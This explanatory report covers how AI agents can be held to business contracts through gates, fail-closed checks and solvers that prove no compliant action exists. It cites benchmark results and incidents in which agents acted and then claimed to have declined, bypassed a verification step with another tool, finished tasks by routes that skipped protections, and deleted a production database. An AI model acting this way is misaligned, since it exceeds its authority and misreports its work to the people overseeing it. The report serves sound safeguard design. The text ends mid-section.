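# What an AI agent should do when no action satisfies its business contract

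## What is a business contract for an AI agent, and what can happen when an action breaks it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and does it through software tools, such as looking up a customer record, sending an email, issuing a refund or preparing a loan offer. An organisation that uses an agent sets conditions on its actions. For example, the agent may refund purchases only up to a certain sum, or must confirm a caller's identity before discussing an account. The agent's business contract is the set of rules, authority limits and duties that its actions must satisfy, written in a form that software can check.

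Agents sometimes propose actions that break these conditions. Often another action would serve the customer and meet every condition, and it makes sense to find it. In other cases, no available action meets them all. The software then has to stop without doing damage, and someone must have decided beforehand what stopping involves. Work on program correctness, computer security and fault recovery is relevant to both situations, but each field has its own vocabulary, so the terms need to be defined first.

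An AI agent's business contract is closer to a versioned policy file than to a legal contract such as a loan agreement, which binds a lender and a borrower and which a court can enforce. The organisation writes the business contract, revises it when policy changes and applies it to its own software. The customer may never learn that it exists. Breaking a term is first a fault in the organisation's own process. Some terms may restate the law, so a breach may also be unlawful, but that has to be determined separately.

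### From proposal to gate

A proposed action is a tool call or decision that an agent has put forward but that has not yet taken effect. For example, the model might write a structured request to create an offer for a named customer at a given amount, but nothing outside the model changes until other software executes that request. A gate is a check outside the model that every proposed action must pass before it runs.

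In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) describe a gate they built for a working business application with customer records. Each of the agent's actions has a typed declaration that lists the inputs it accepts, the permission it needs, a validation test and the function that performs it. Before the model plans anything, the system works out which actions the current user may perform and hides the rest. If a permission test crashes, the system hides that action too.

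After the model picks an action, the gate checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same validation rules that the application uses for its human users. If the action passes, it runs through the application's ordinary services. A failed check produces a typed error (permission denied, argument missing, validation failed), often with details such as the names of the missing fields, which the model can use to try again. The system holds sensitive actions until a person confirms them.

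A gate can only test for what someone has written down. When Sohail and Haider switched off their safety layers, two changes to the wrong record passed every remaining check in the application because the user had permission and the data were well formed. In this report, an action is compliant if it satisfies every applicable term of the contract in the current state. A compliant action can still be wrong. Compliance can also change with the state. For example, an offer that complies in the morning may no longer comply after the applicant takes on another debt.

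### The parts of a contract

Published definitions differ a good deal. A convenient one comes from *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents. It defines a behaviour contract as b = (C, I, A, V, G).

- C is the context: the caller's authority, the state of the session and the evidence that the agent needs before it may decide. For a lender's agent the evidence might be a verified income and a current list of debts.
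- I is the input domain, meaning the request, event or delegated task that triggers the contract.
- A is the class of acceptable outcomes. It can contain many different valid resolutions, and also qualified abstentions and referrals to a person. Any member satisfies the contract.
- V is the verdict, a procedure that grades a run of the agent from start to finish. Coded tests cover matters such as permissions and arithmetic, while a model with a calibrated rubric grades matters such as whether the stated reasons are faithful to the evidence. A run passes only if both parts pass, and for safety rules an inconclusive grade counts as a failure.
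- G is the operating envelope: limits on response time, tokens (the units of text that a model processes), tool calls and cost, together with absolute security prohibitions.

A business cap, such as a ceiling on a borrower's debts, fits better under A than under G, because it rules out any offer above the ceiling as an acceptable outcome. V contains the arithmetic that tests the cap. At run time, the gate applies the same rule earlier, to a single proposal. Song presents all this as an engineering method and has little experimental evidence for it. One of the two case studies is a small deterministic function with no language model, and the other uses constructed numbers.

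For a contract's evidence requirement, Song gives each item of evidence one of four statuses: resolved with a value, empty match (the lookup worked and found nothing), lookup error, or stale. If a required item is unresolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name what is missing. In the deterministic case study, a program had to allocate 600 kilowatts of demand across two data centres, one with 400 kilowatts free and one with no record at all. A common coding idiom treated the missing record as zero, so the program reported a 200-kilowatt shortage that the evidence did not establish. The version under contract returned "insufficient evidence" and named the site with no record. Similarly, a credit file that fails to load does not prove that an applicant has no debts.

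A correct answer can still lack authority. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) uses the term "misclosure" for output that would pass a competence check but nobody can properly ratify, such as a correct answer that rests on an outdated policy document or one that the agent executes without approval. It also lists a different hazard, conflict between contracts, where two sets of terms impose inconsistent requirements on one action.

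Contracts also contain duties, which the agent has to carry out. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes a task that retires an old storage object and then activates its replacement. These are two obligations, and cleaning up after a failure in one does not fulfill the other. Stopping everything can leave approved work unfinished. A contract with only prohibitions would not cover these duties, because an agent could satisfy it by doing nothing.

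Other papers define the contract differently. The seven-part contract in *Agent Contracts* (2026), C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ), centres on resource and time limits. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. In its refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent then issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The notation also varies between papers. A means acceptable outcomes in Song's scheme but an assumption in the refund example, and C can be the context or the whole contract.

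### Hard limits and soft limits

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) divides both a contract's invariants (conditions that should hold throughout) and its rules on authority, such as tool use and spending, into hard and soft limits. Breaking a hard limit even once is a breach, but an agent may briefly break a soft limit if it corrects the violation in time.

Two numbers define "in time". The soft score at each turn is the share of soft terms that hold. The number δ is how far this score may fall below 1, and k is how many turns the agent has to bring it back. If the preconditions hold at the start, an agent satisfies the contract when, with probability at least p, it breaks no hard term during the whole session and, also with probability at least p, every drop of the soft score below 1 − δ ends within k turns. For example, suppose there are ten soft terms,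 δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If two terms fail at once, the score falls to 0.8, and at least one of them must hold again within three turns.

The contract maps violated soft terms to corrective actions, but it has no such repair for a hard breach. This is a strong reason to test hard limits at the gate, before a proposal takes effect, when a rejection results in a failed attempt instead of a breach.

### After a violation

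Four things can happen once a proposed action has failed its check, or the check itself has failed.

An action that breaks the contract may still run, even if nobody decided to allow it. If the gate crashes or times out and the surrounding code treats the absence of a refusal as approval, the action runs. Engineers call this failing open. An agent can also get around a denial by using another tool or another agent, so Song forbids this.

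Or the system may recover, which means finding and carrying out a compliant action after the gate rejects the first proposal. The new proposal must also pass the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues use "recovery" differently, to mean correcting a soft violation that has already occurred. If an earlier action has taken effect and cannot simply be undone, the remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets it, as a refund offsets a charge.

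The system may escalate the case to a person with authority to decide it. Song's gate has three results: "Authorized", "Denied", and "Needs Approval", which is used for escalation. When approval is needed, the gate halts the run before any side effect and saves its state, so that work can resume after the person approves or rejects the action. Song distinguishes escalation from abstaining, which is for inadequate evidence, and from clarifying, which is for ambiguous requests that the caller can settle.

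Finally, the system may fail closed, meaning it withholds the action when it cannot confirm that the action complies. One of Song's test scenarios combines this with escalation. While the policy service is down, a customer asks whether a product review meets the guidelines, then presses the agent for a best guess. The correct response is to leave the review unpublished, admit that the policy is unavailable and send the case to a human reviewer.

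Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, separate routes that continue the task, such as retrying, replanning or rolling back to an earlier state, from routes that withhold continuation, such as halting or escalating. They also require the governing policy to permit at least one response to every event within its scope. Given this requirement, a case is infeasible when no available action is compliant, not counting stopping and escalating as actions, because they are the responses that remain in such a case.

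Zhang and Liu judge the decision separately from the result, because an agent can finish its task after an impermissible recovery or leave it undone after correctly halting. They require test cases in which halting is wrong as well as cases in which continuing is wrong, since otherwise a system that always halted would look faultless. A gate makes the same kind of mistake as an agent that halts wrongly when it blocks a compliant action, which is called a false rejection.

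### Two older ideas

Failing closed comes from a computer security principle that E. Glaser suggested in 1965 and that has been known in the literature as fail-safe defaults since 1975. A system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, instead of permitting access unless a rule forbids it. This makes designers' mistakes easier to detect. If they get a permission wrong, the system refuses a legitimate user and the fault is soon discovered, but if they forget a prohibition, the system lets the wrong person in and nobody may notice in normal use.

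Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, show the same asymmetry in an agent. Suppose a specification covers only reading and answering email, and the agent reads a message, leaks a password and then replies. A monitor that checks only for violations of the email rule finds none. If the specification instead forbids everything except reading and replying, the leak is an obvious violation.

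The contract idea comes from software engineering. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, illustrates it with a Paris courier. The client pays 100 francs and hands over a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and has no side longer than 2 metres. The courier delivers it within four hours and need not deal with parcels that are too big, too heavy or unpaid. A software routine can have a similar contract, with preconditions that the caller must meet, postconditions that the routine must deliver, and invariants that hold before and after every call from outside. Song adapts all three for AI agents. Preconditions become required evidence and caller authority, postconditions become the class of acceptable outcomes, and invariants become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces.

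Meyer also worked out what a routine should do when its way of fulfilling the contract fails. It may restore a consistent state and try again, perhaps with another strategy, which he calls resumption. If no strategy is left, it restores a consistent state and reports failure to its caller, which he calls organized panic. In a rare third case, the false alarm, execution continues. His example asks a user to type a whole number and reports failure after five unsuccessful attempts. This pattern of bounded retries followed by an orderly stop suits agents well. His view of violations suits them less well, because he considers a broken precondition or postcondition always a bug, never an expected special case, while anyone who lets a language model draft proposals has to expect some to be rejected in ordinary operation.

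### The loan example

In an invented example, an applicant earns $4,000 a month and already pays $1,100 a month on debts. She asks for $30,000 over 60 months at 9% a year, and the lender's agent proposes a loan on those terms. The contract caps total debt payments at 40% of income, or $1,600 a month, which leaves $500 a month for the new loan.

The equal monthly payment on a loan of size L is L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), where r is the monthly rate, here 0.75%, and n is the number of payments, here 60. For $30,000, the payment is about $623. That would bring her monthly total to about $1,723, or 43% of income, so the gate rejects the proposal.

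The rate and term are fixed for this product, so the agent can change only the amount. The lender also sets a minimum loan size, and both the minimum and the 40% cap are hard limits. In one variant of the example, the minimum is $20,000, and a $24,000 loan complies at about $498 a month. In the other, the minimum is $25,000, and no loan complies because even the smallest costs about $519 a month, which exceeds the cap.

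## Can an agent be left to stop by itself?

In the second variant of the loan example, no loan complies, so the agent should make no offer and explain why. Without a gate, the cap and the minimum are only text in the model's instructions. The lender then stays within its contract only if, for every such applicant, the model works out that no loan complies and doesn't offer one.

### How often agents hold back

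Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested this kind of restraint in 17 language models. Their benchmark, AgentAbstain, has 263 pairs of tasks that run in 42 simulated software environments. Both tasks in a pair use the same environment, and in one the agent should do the job. The other changes one detail, such as a name in the request, a field in a record or one of the tools, so that doing the job would be wrong, harmful or unjustified, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

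An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that chooses between acting and refusing at random cannot score above 25%.

In about half of the pairs, the job involves a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file. For these, a program checks whether the agent made the change, and another model, GPT-5.4, judges whether the agent's final message amounts to a refusal. To pass the should-abstain task, the agent must both leave things unchanged and explain that it is holding back, so stopping silently does not count as abstaining. The remaining pairs ask only for a report or an analysis, so they are scored only on GPT-5.4's judgement of the message.

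The pairs fall into eight categories. In five, the agent could spot the problem from the request or the list of tools before acting. In the other three, the problem appears only after the agent starts using its tools. Each average below is the plain mean of the 17 models' scores on pairs.

| Category | When the problem appears | Average | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | Before any tool use | 51% | 69.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
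| Ambiguous action | Before any tool use | 39% | 53.3% (GLM-5) |
| Conflicting constraints | Before any tool use | 33% | 68.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| High stakes | Before any tool use | 36% | 53.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Insufficient tools | Before any tool use | 67% | 96.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Tool failure | During the task | 56% | 76.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| Conflicting evidence | During the task | 28% | 40.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
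| Emergent risk | During the task | 55% | 74.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Over all categories, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, which is a statistical tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.4% and GPT-5.5 passed 52.5%. The other 13 models scored below 50%, with GPT-4o lowest at 33.0%. Three human annotators each rated at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed, so faulty tasks probably caused few of the failures. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models are unreliable.

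Not all of these tasks are infeasible cases. When a parameter is missing, for instance, the caller can often supply it and the agent can carry on. The closest categories are insufficient tools and conflicting constraints. Agents were fairly good at recognising that they lacked a tool. When constraints conflicted, they abstained correctly only 41% of the time, although they completed the same tasks without the conflict 90% of the time. The loan with a $25,000 minimum resembles the conflicting constraints but is probably harder, because the conflict appears only after someone calculates the monthly payment.

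Being able to do a task did not help models abstain correctly. On average, they got 80.6% of the should-act tasks right and 59.1% of the should-abstain tasks. A model that solved the should-act task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other (the average correlation was −0.10). Agents also refused about as often whether or not their actions would have consequences. The judging model classed 63.0% of responses as refusals when the task involved a change and 62.0% when it involved only providing information.

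### What happens when they do not

Liu and colleagues took the runs in which the agent should have abstained and sorted them by what it did and what it told the user. The agent abstained properly in 59.9% of them. In 19.7% it neither held back nor refused, so the user received a confident but wrong result. In another 17.8% it withheld the action but did not clearly refuse. This does no direct harm, but nobody learns that the case needs attention, and the agent would still break a business contract that requires it to refer such cases.

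The most worrying runs are the remaining 115 (2.6%), in which the agent acted and then told the user it had declined. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. It happened in about one in ten of the runs in which GPT-5.1 should have refrained from changing something.

An apology after the event does little good, as some of the individual cases show. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 posted $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account had too little money. Even Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two best scorers, once used another tool to bypass a verification step that the task required.

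In 74% of failures in the three categories where the problem appears during the task, the agent had already received a tool result that revealed the problem and went ahead anyway. Missing information therefore explains only a minority of these failures, and better access to the facts would not have been enough. The action has to depend on the fact through a mechanism that the agent cannot reason its way around, such as a gate.

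An agent can also cause trouble by simply trying to be helpful. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when a service that protects a task fails, such as a scan before an upload or a backup before an edit, some agents finish the task another way, without the protection. Anyone who checked only whether the task was finished would count such a run as a success.

A real case from April 2026 has some of the same features. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a reposted trade report, the agent had run into mismatched credentials during a routine task in a test environment. It deleted a storage volume to fix the problem, though it could have stopped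 and asked someone.

The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a public post, and press coverage such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) is based on that post. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because the hosting provider's interface let one call erase the data and the backups without confirmation. His account shows that a model's failure to stop can do serious damage when no other safeguard can block the action it proposes, though a single account cannot show how common such events are.

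### Giving the model explicit rules

AgentAbstain leaves a good deal to the agent's judgement, and a model might do better with the rules spelled out. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, ran an experiment close to this, with three newer models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. A program generated 300 fictional company projects, each of which had to pass five or six internal reviews, covering matters such as security, legal terms and purchasing. The model acted as the reviewer. It received the policy in the form of executable rules, together with an authoritative record of the facts, and had to return one of five decisions, from GO to NO_GO, with its findings and evidence. (Canale calls each review a gate, but a model makes the decision there, so it is not a gate in the sense used here.)

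The models usually decided correctly. Gemini was right in all of its 1,694 reviews, Luna in 1,668 of 1,700 and DeepSeek in 1,619 of 1,700. Across all 5,094 reviews, Canale counted two false approvals, where a project received permission to proceed although the rules required rework, suspension or refusal. This record is much better than the AgentAbstain scores would suggest, but the conditions were also much easier because the rules and relevant facts were ready to use. An ordinary program with no language model passed all 1,700 reviews using the same rules and facts. If an organisation can write a contract term as such a rule, it has little reason to let a model decide whether an action complies.

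The experiment also tested whether the models stayed within their authority. A reviewer who found a defect could sometimes request conditional approval, which let the project go ahead while the defect stayed on record to be fixed. The request was valid only if the policy allowed someone to accept each open finding and an active mandate covered that review. Software checked every request and rejected the invalid ones.

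It rejected 466 of Gemini's 864 requests (54%), 40 of Luna's 394, and 14 of DeepSeek's 216. A model could make several requests in one review, and a rejected request was not necessarily an attempt to exceed the model's authority. In one project, Gemini submitted a request that omitted an open finding and another that included a finding whose risk no one could accept. After both were rejected, it correctly sent the project back for rework.

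Still, the software rejected requests most often from the model with the perfect record of decisions. That record therefore reflects both the model and the enforcement software, and Canale warns against treating an authorised final result as proof that the model stayed within its authority on its own. The experiment had no version without the check, so it cannot show how many of the rejected approvals would otherwise have gone through.

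One of the two false approvals is an example of failing open. The system forced DeepSeek to finalise a review, and the model submitted a placeholder GO for a project whose overlapping network addresses required NO_GO. Canale concludes that finalisation must never silently supply an approval. A timeout, an exhausted budget or a malformed record should lead to a predefined failure state. The placeholder was one error among 1,700 DeepSeek reviews. But one forced ending is enough to trigger a default approval, and forced endings are most likely in long or difficult cases, where an unexamined approval is hardest to justify. In the other false approval, Luna passed a legal review although a required data-processing agreement was missing.

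Canale also shows that some failures to stop come from missing information rather than the model's poor judgement. He compared two versions of a project whose 26 Word documents had identical text. The versions differed only in the supplier's due-diligence status, which was recorded in a separate data file and changed the correct decision from GO to REWORK. A model, person or gate that sees only the Word documents cannot be right about both versions.

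### The checks that real systems have

Few organisations intend to rely on the model alone, and most agent software contains some checks, but those checks may not enforce what the system needs. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems, including coding tools, research assistants and personal assistants, and found 496 places where a program sends a request to a language model and then acts on the reply. Each such call site has its own contract, which covers what the program should check before the call, what the request should contain and what the program should check before it uses the reply. This is broader than a business contract because it also includes technical matters, such as whether the reply has the right format.

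Missing checks are hard to find by reading code, because someone who starts from the code tends to accept its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore had one AI agent describe what each call was meant to achieve, without referring to its existing checks. A second agent, which never saw the code, used the description to derive the constraints the call needed. A third extracted the constraints the code contained, and a fourth compared the two sets. Human reviewers checked every step, either in full or by sampling, and made 17,428 judgements in total.

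The program ran checks in code both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but only 26 of the 492 sites that could be scored (5.3%) satisfied their whole expected contract. The 5.3% figure is strict because a site fails if it misses even one constraint. It also depends on the derived contracts being reasonable, although reviewers who could not see the code agreed closely that they were. Results were also poor on less strict measures, with the typical site satisfying a third of its contract and 63% of all expected constraints having some gap.

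Most of the gap comes from incomplete checks. For 39% of the expected constraints, the program tested the right property but only for some values, conditions or code paths. Another 15% had no check, and for 5% the program allowed the behaviour that the constraint forbade. The remaining 4% had a check that came too late or was too weak.

Programs tend to check the form of a reply more carefully than its meaning. For example, they test whether the reply can be parsed, but may not test whether the action it names was offered to the model. JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, chose a tool from outside its list of candidates in all five runs of one test, with no attacker involved. Other constraints appear only in the prompt, and the program never checks whether the model followed them. This was true of 67% of the constraints in that part of the contract. Code could have checked 268 of the constraints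 left to the prompt.

Some checks also approve an action when the check itself fails. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional policy check in which a model's reply determines whether to allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. If the reply is empty, cannot be parsed or never arrives, the code treats the call as allowed. Two later safeguards would block the call on an error, but neither takes effect because the error has already been converted to an ordinary approval. In another system, Skyvern, the policy check correctly denied an action in every run, but the rest of the program never read the denial.

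Weng and colleagues found 1,697 gaps but judged that only 114 were part of a route from a bad reply to harm. These came down to 60 distinct weaknesses. Tests triggered 38 of them, nearly all with a real model producing the bad reply. Small code changes stopped the original failure in all 38 cases and closed 23 of the weaknesses completely. So the usual problem is incomplete enforcement, which programmers can often repair, and the number of checks is a poor guide to whether enforcement is incomplete.

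### The case for trusting the model more

Newer models may abstain more reliably. In AgentAbstain, accuracy on tasks where the model should abstain rose by 22 percentage points between the two Gemini models and by 13 points across the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). All 17 models were older than the ones Canale tested, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

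This trend may not generalize. The Gemini comparison is between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Claude comparison is between Haiku and Opus. In both, the newer model is also larger, so size may account for some of the improvement. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models were better at acting but worse at abstaining. Newer models are therefore not always more restrained, and developers may have to train for restraint separately.

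A model's own refusals do prevent some harm. Weng and colleagues could not trigger 22 weaknesses, 15 of them because the model or a safety layer at its provider refused to produce the dangerous reply. They ran these tests on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and another might have refused more or less often.

Gates can also be wrong. The Gemini CLI check is a gate that uses a language model, and it can fail open more easily than a cautious model would. A purely mechanical check may instead reject good work for trivial reasons. Canale's scoring program required reviewers to quote their evidence exactly, and 85 of Gemini's reviews failed only because of this rule, although their decisions were correct. Once he accepted differences in field order and number formatting, 69 of the 85 passed. The program only scored finished reviews, but a gate with the same rule would have wrongly rejected those 69.

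Some requirements are also hard to write as code at all. Of the 38 weaknesses that Weng and colleagues patched, 15 remained partly open, in some cases because the decision required understanding meaning, which a fixed pattern cannot do. Model judgement will be useful in such cases, if only to recognise that a person should look at them.

The model is still not enough on its own to enforce a hard limit. Claude Opus 4.7 mishandled about a fifth of the tasks on which it should have abstained. AgentAbstain deliberately concentrates difficult cases, so the rate in ordinary business would probably be lower, but an organisation with no outside check would struggle to measure it, especially when an agent acts and then reports that it declined. Replacing the model can also change the rate, even if nobody changes the code.

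## How can a system tell that no compliant action exists?

A gate tests one proposal at a time, so a rejection shows only that the proposed action breaks the contract. Suppose the lender's agent proposes a $30,000 loan and lowers the amount by $1,000 after each rejection. The gate rejects the first five proposals, the last of which is for $26,000. This happens in both variants of the loan example, although a $24,000 loan complies in one and no loan complies in the other. To tell the variants apart, the system has to reason about all the available actions, including those the agent never proposed.

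### The compliant set

The compliant set contains every compliant action that is available to the agent now. For a state s,

F(s) = {a ∈ Act(s) : c(a, s) is true for every applicable term c},

where Act(s) is the list of actions available in s. A case is infeasible when F(s) is empty (stopping and escalating still don't count as actions).

*Toward a Science of Intent* defines a similar set, the "delegation envelope", using four groups of terms. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the meaning of the request, is based on admissible evidence, follows a permitted procedure and is within the agent's authority. In the paper's travel example, an agent may rebook a trip on its own if the new flight is domestic, is in the same cabin and costs at most $200 more.

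Whether an agent has a compliant action depends partly on how finely the organisation has divided up its actions. Suppose the agent can only buy tickets, and every remaining flight costs $300 more than the contract allows. It then has no compliant action, but it may have one if the organisation lets it draft an itinerary without buying the tickets.

Tasks with several steps also require the members of the set to be whole plans, because steps that are allowed separately can be forbidden together. For example, an organisation may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both for the same payment.

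### Five explanations for finding nothing

A search can fail to find a compliant action for at least five reasons. The system should withhold the action in every case, so the cases can look identical to the customer, but they require different follow-up work.

| Explanation | How to recognise it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No compliant action exists | A completed proof covers every available action | Stop, and report the conflicting terms to someone with authority over them |
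| The search ran out of budget | Some actions remain untested and no proof excludes them | Search longer or differently, or stop and report an incomplete search |
| A required fact is missing | A check has no result, and the result could change the answer | Obtain the fact, or hold the case until a deadline |
| Two rules contradict each other | No facts about the customer would allow an action to satisfy both | Send the contract to the people who maintain it |
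| The gate rejects valid actions | An action known to comply fails the check | Repair the gate and rerun the affected cases |

*Toward a Science of Intent* has names for some of these. "Undersearch" means the contract is clear but the agent's candidate is wrong or weak, and more computation may help. "Overclosure" means the envelope is narrower than policy and risk justify, as when an agent escalates a trivial, reversible action that policy allows it to take. Overclosure can happen even when the gate works perfectly, if someone wrote a term too strictly. In the paper's example of a contract conflict, an evidence rule requires a source that a privacy rule forbids the agent to open.

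The taxonomy doesn't cover cases like the loan, where the rules are consistent but one applicant's circumstances exclude every offer. It is also purely conceptual, with no experiments to test its central prediction that extra search helps little when the gap is in meaning, evidence or authority, though that prediction is plausible.

### Proving that the set is empty

For the loan, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that the lender now also lets the agent choose a shorter term, up to the 60-month maximum. The applicant has $500 a month available, and the largest loan that this can repay over n months at 0.75% a month is

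500 × (1 − 1.0075⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.0075.

This amount grows with n, so the longest term allows the largest loan. The limit is about $15,720 at 36 months, $20,090 at 48 months and $24,090 at 60 months. Even the largest is below the $25,000 minimum, so no combination of amount and term complies, and there is no need to test each one.

A constraint solver does the same for rules in general. It takes a list of decisions, the possible values for each, and the rules that restrict them. It tries a value, works out which other values the rules then exclude, and backtracks when a decision has no possible values left. If it finds a combination that satisfies every rule, it returns it. If it has excluded every branch, it reports that the problem is unsatisfiable, which proves that no combination satisfies every rule.

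A bare "unsatisfiable" result is not very useful to the person who receives the case, because it doesn't identify the rules responsible. A minimal conflicting set does identify them, since it is a group of rules that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were removed. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a simple way to find one, called deletion filtering. The solver removes each rule in turn and tests the rest. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, the removed rule was unnecessary to the conflict and stays out; otherwise it goes back in. This takes one test per rule.

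Suppose the lender has five rules: the 9% rate, the 60-month maximum, the 40% cap, the $25,000 minimum and a $40,000 ceiling on any loan. Without the ceiling there is still no compliant loan, so the ceiling stays out. Removing any of the other four makes a loan possible, so these four are the minimal conflicting set. Quite small changes are enough:

| Term relaxed | Change | A loan that then complies |
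|---|---|---|
| Annual rate | 9% to 7.4% | $25,000 over 60 months, just under $500 a month |
| Longest term | 60 to 63 months | $25,000 at 9%, about $499 a month |
| Cap on debt payments | 40% to 40.5% of income | $25,000 at 9% over 60 months, about $519 a month |
| Minimum loan | $25,000 to $24,000 | $24,000 at 9% over 60 months, about $498 a month |

All these loans are also below the ceiling. The agent has no authority to make any of the changes. The calculation gives the lender's staff a short list to consider, but it cannot show which change, if any, the lender should prefer.

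"Minimal" means only that the set contains no unnecessary rule. A contract can have several such sets. Deletion filtering finds one of them, so relaxing a rule in that set may uncover another conflict. The method also assumes the facts are correct. If the applicant's file listed existing debt payments of $1,100 a month but she actually paid $1,080, she would have $520 available and the $25,000 loan would comply, so the proof's conclusion would be false.

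### Whether the solver has the right rules

A solver can also correctly prove that no solution exists for a set of rules that misstates the problem. In Sarkar's experiments, a language model translates a problem from ordinary language into rules for a solver called clingo. If the model adds a restriction that was not in the problem, clingo may correctly report that the rules are unsatisfiable even though the original problem has a solution, and that report looks the same as one for a problem with no solution.

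A model told only that no solution exists may respond by discarding a genuine rule. Sarkar's benchmark has 77 problems, such as rosters and seating plans, and 14 are infeasible. When DeepSeek-V3.2 learned only that the solver, clingo, had found no answer, it revised its rules until the system returned a false solution in 11 of the 14 infeasible cases (79%). When it also received a minimal conflicting set, this happened in one case (7%). One of the problems was to colour four points, all connected to each other, with three colours so that no connected pair matched. When the model received only clingo's message, it weakened the colouring rule and the system returned an invalid colouring. When it also received the conflicting set, it kept the rule and the system correctly reported that the problem was infeasible.

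The better message also told the model that it could leave its rules unchanged if the problem was infeasible. That permission may account for some of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the rest of the message. Only one of the two models benefited. The stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, produced no false solutions with either message.

Gemma handled 98.7% of the 77 problems correctly when it reasoned step by step without a solver, compared with 89.6% when it used clingo and conflict reports. Nearly all the difference came from duty scheduling, where the model's first translation was wrong every time. The solver adds a proof for the individual case, which is valuable only if the translation is right. A lender can make a correct translation more likely by translating the contract once and having people review the result, so that only the applicant's facts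 change from case to case.

Problem size also limits what a solver can prove. Sarkar left large infeasible problems out of the benchmark because clingo could not prove them infeasible quickly. A solver that hits its time limit has not proved that a problem is infeasible, so the software around it must record the search as incomplete.

### Rules that contradict each other

An organisation can look for contradictory rules before any customer arrives. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent, a framework that tests whether all the contracts in a library could apply and be satisfied at the same time. If not, it lists every minimal set of conflicting contracts.

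Some of these sets are harmless. For example, one contract may require a purchase order on business accounts while another forbids purchase orders on personal accounts, and no account is both. ContrAgent therefore checks whether the contracts can apply at the same time and reports a conflict only if they can.

The loan rules would pass this test because they allow a loan to someone with smaller debts. Their conflict appears only once the applicant's figures are known, so an organisation needs to run the advance test and also check each case. The advance test also covers only the rules in the library. For τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, ContrAgent's library held 37 rules that software could check from tool names, inputs and the order of calls. It left out rules that depend on facts in the customer database, so the test could not find contradictions involving those rules.

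### Checks with three results

A check that returns only true or false can't report that a fact is missing. If the software treats a failed credit lookup as zero debts, the applicant seems able to repay a loan of about $77,000. If it treats the failure as a breach, it may reject a compliant loan and record the case as infeasible.

The testing method that Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, propose gives each mandatory check three possible results: pass, fail and unknown. The results combine into one decision about the action in a fixed order of priority:

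- If any check fails, the decision is to deny.
- If none fails but an unknown needs new authority or an institutional judgement, the decision is to escalate.
- If the only unknowns are ones that waiting could resolve, the decision is to hold.
- If every applicable check passes, the decision is to allow.

Each held action has a condition for reviewing it, a deadline, and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. When new information arrives, the system repeats all the checks and decides again. Before an allowed action runs, the system must reserve any shared resource it needs, such as money or stock, so that two allowed actions can't spend the same funds. Wang and colleagues don't let a check pass merely because it seems irrelevant; someone must have declared beforehand that it doesn't apply to that kind of action. They have published test cases for some of these rules but have not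 validated the method on working systems.

The same logic extends from single actions to the set of compliant actions. The set is not empty if at least one action passes every check, and it is empty if every action fails at least one. Otherwise the answer is unknown, and the system should not record the case as infeasible.

A system can sometimes prove that no compliant action exists even when a fact is missing. Suppose an applicant earns $1,200 a month and her credit file is unavailable. The 40% cap allows her at most $480 a month for all debts, but the smallest loan costs about $519 a month. No loan can comply whatever the file contains, so the lender can close the case without waiting for it.

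### Safe, but unable to finish

Sometimes an agent can wait safely indefinitely but has no guaranteed way to complete its task. Zhong and Zhu (2026) formalize this difference between staying safe and being able to guarantee completion in *AI Harness*. They model software that sits between a language model and its tools. The software receives each proposal and then intervenes, for example by accepting it, delaying it or switching tools. The environment may then respond in any of several ways.

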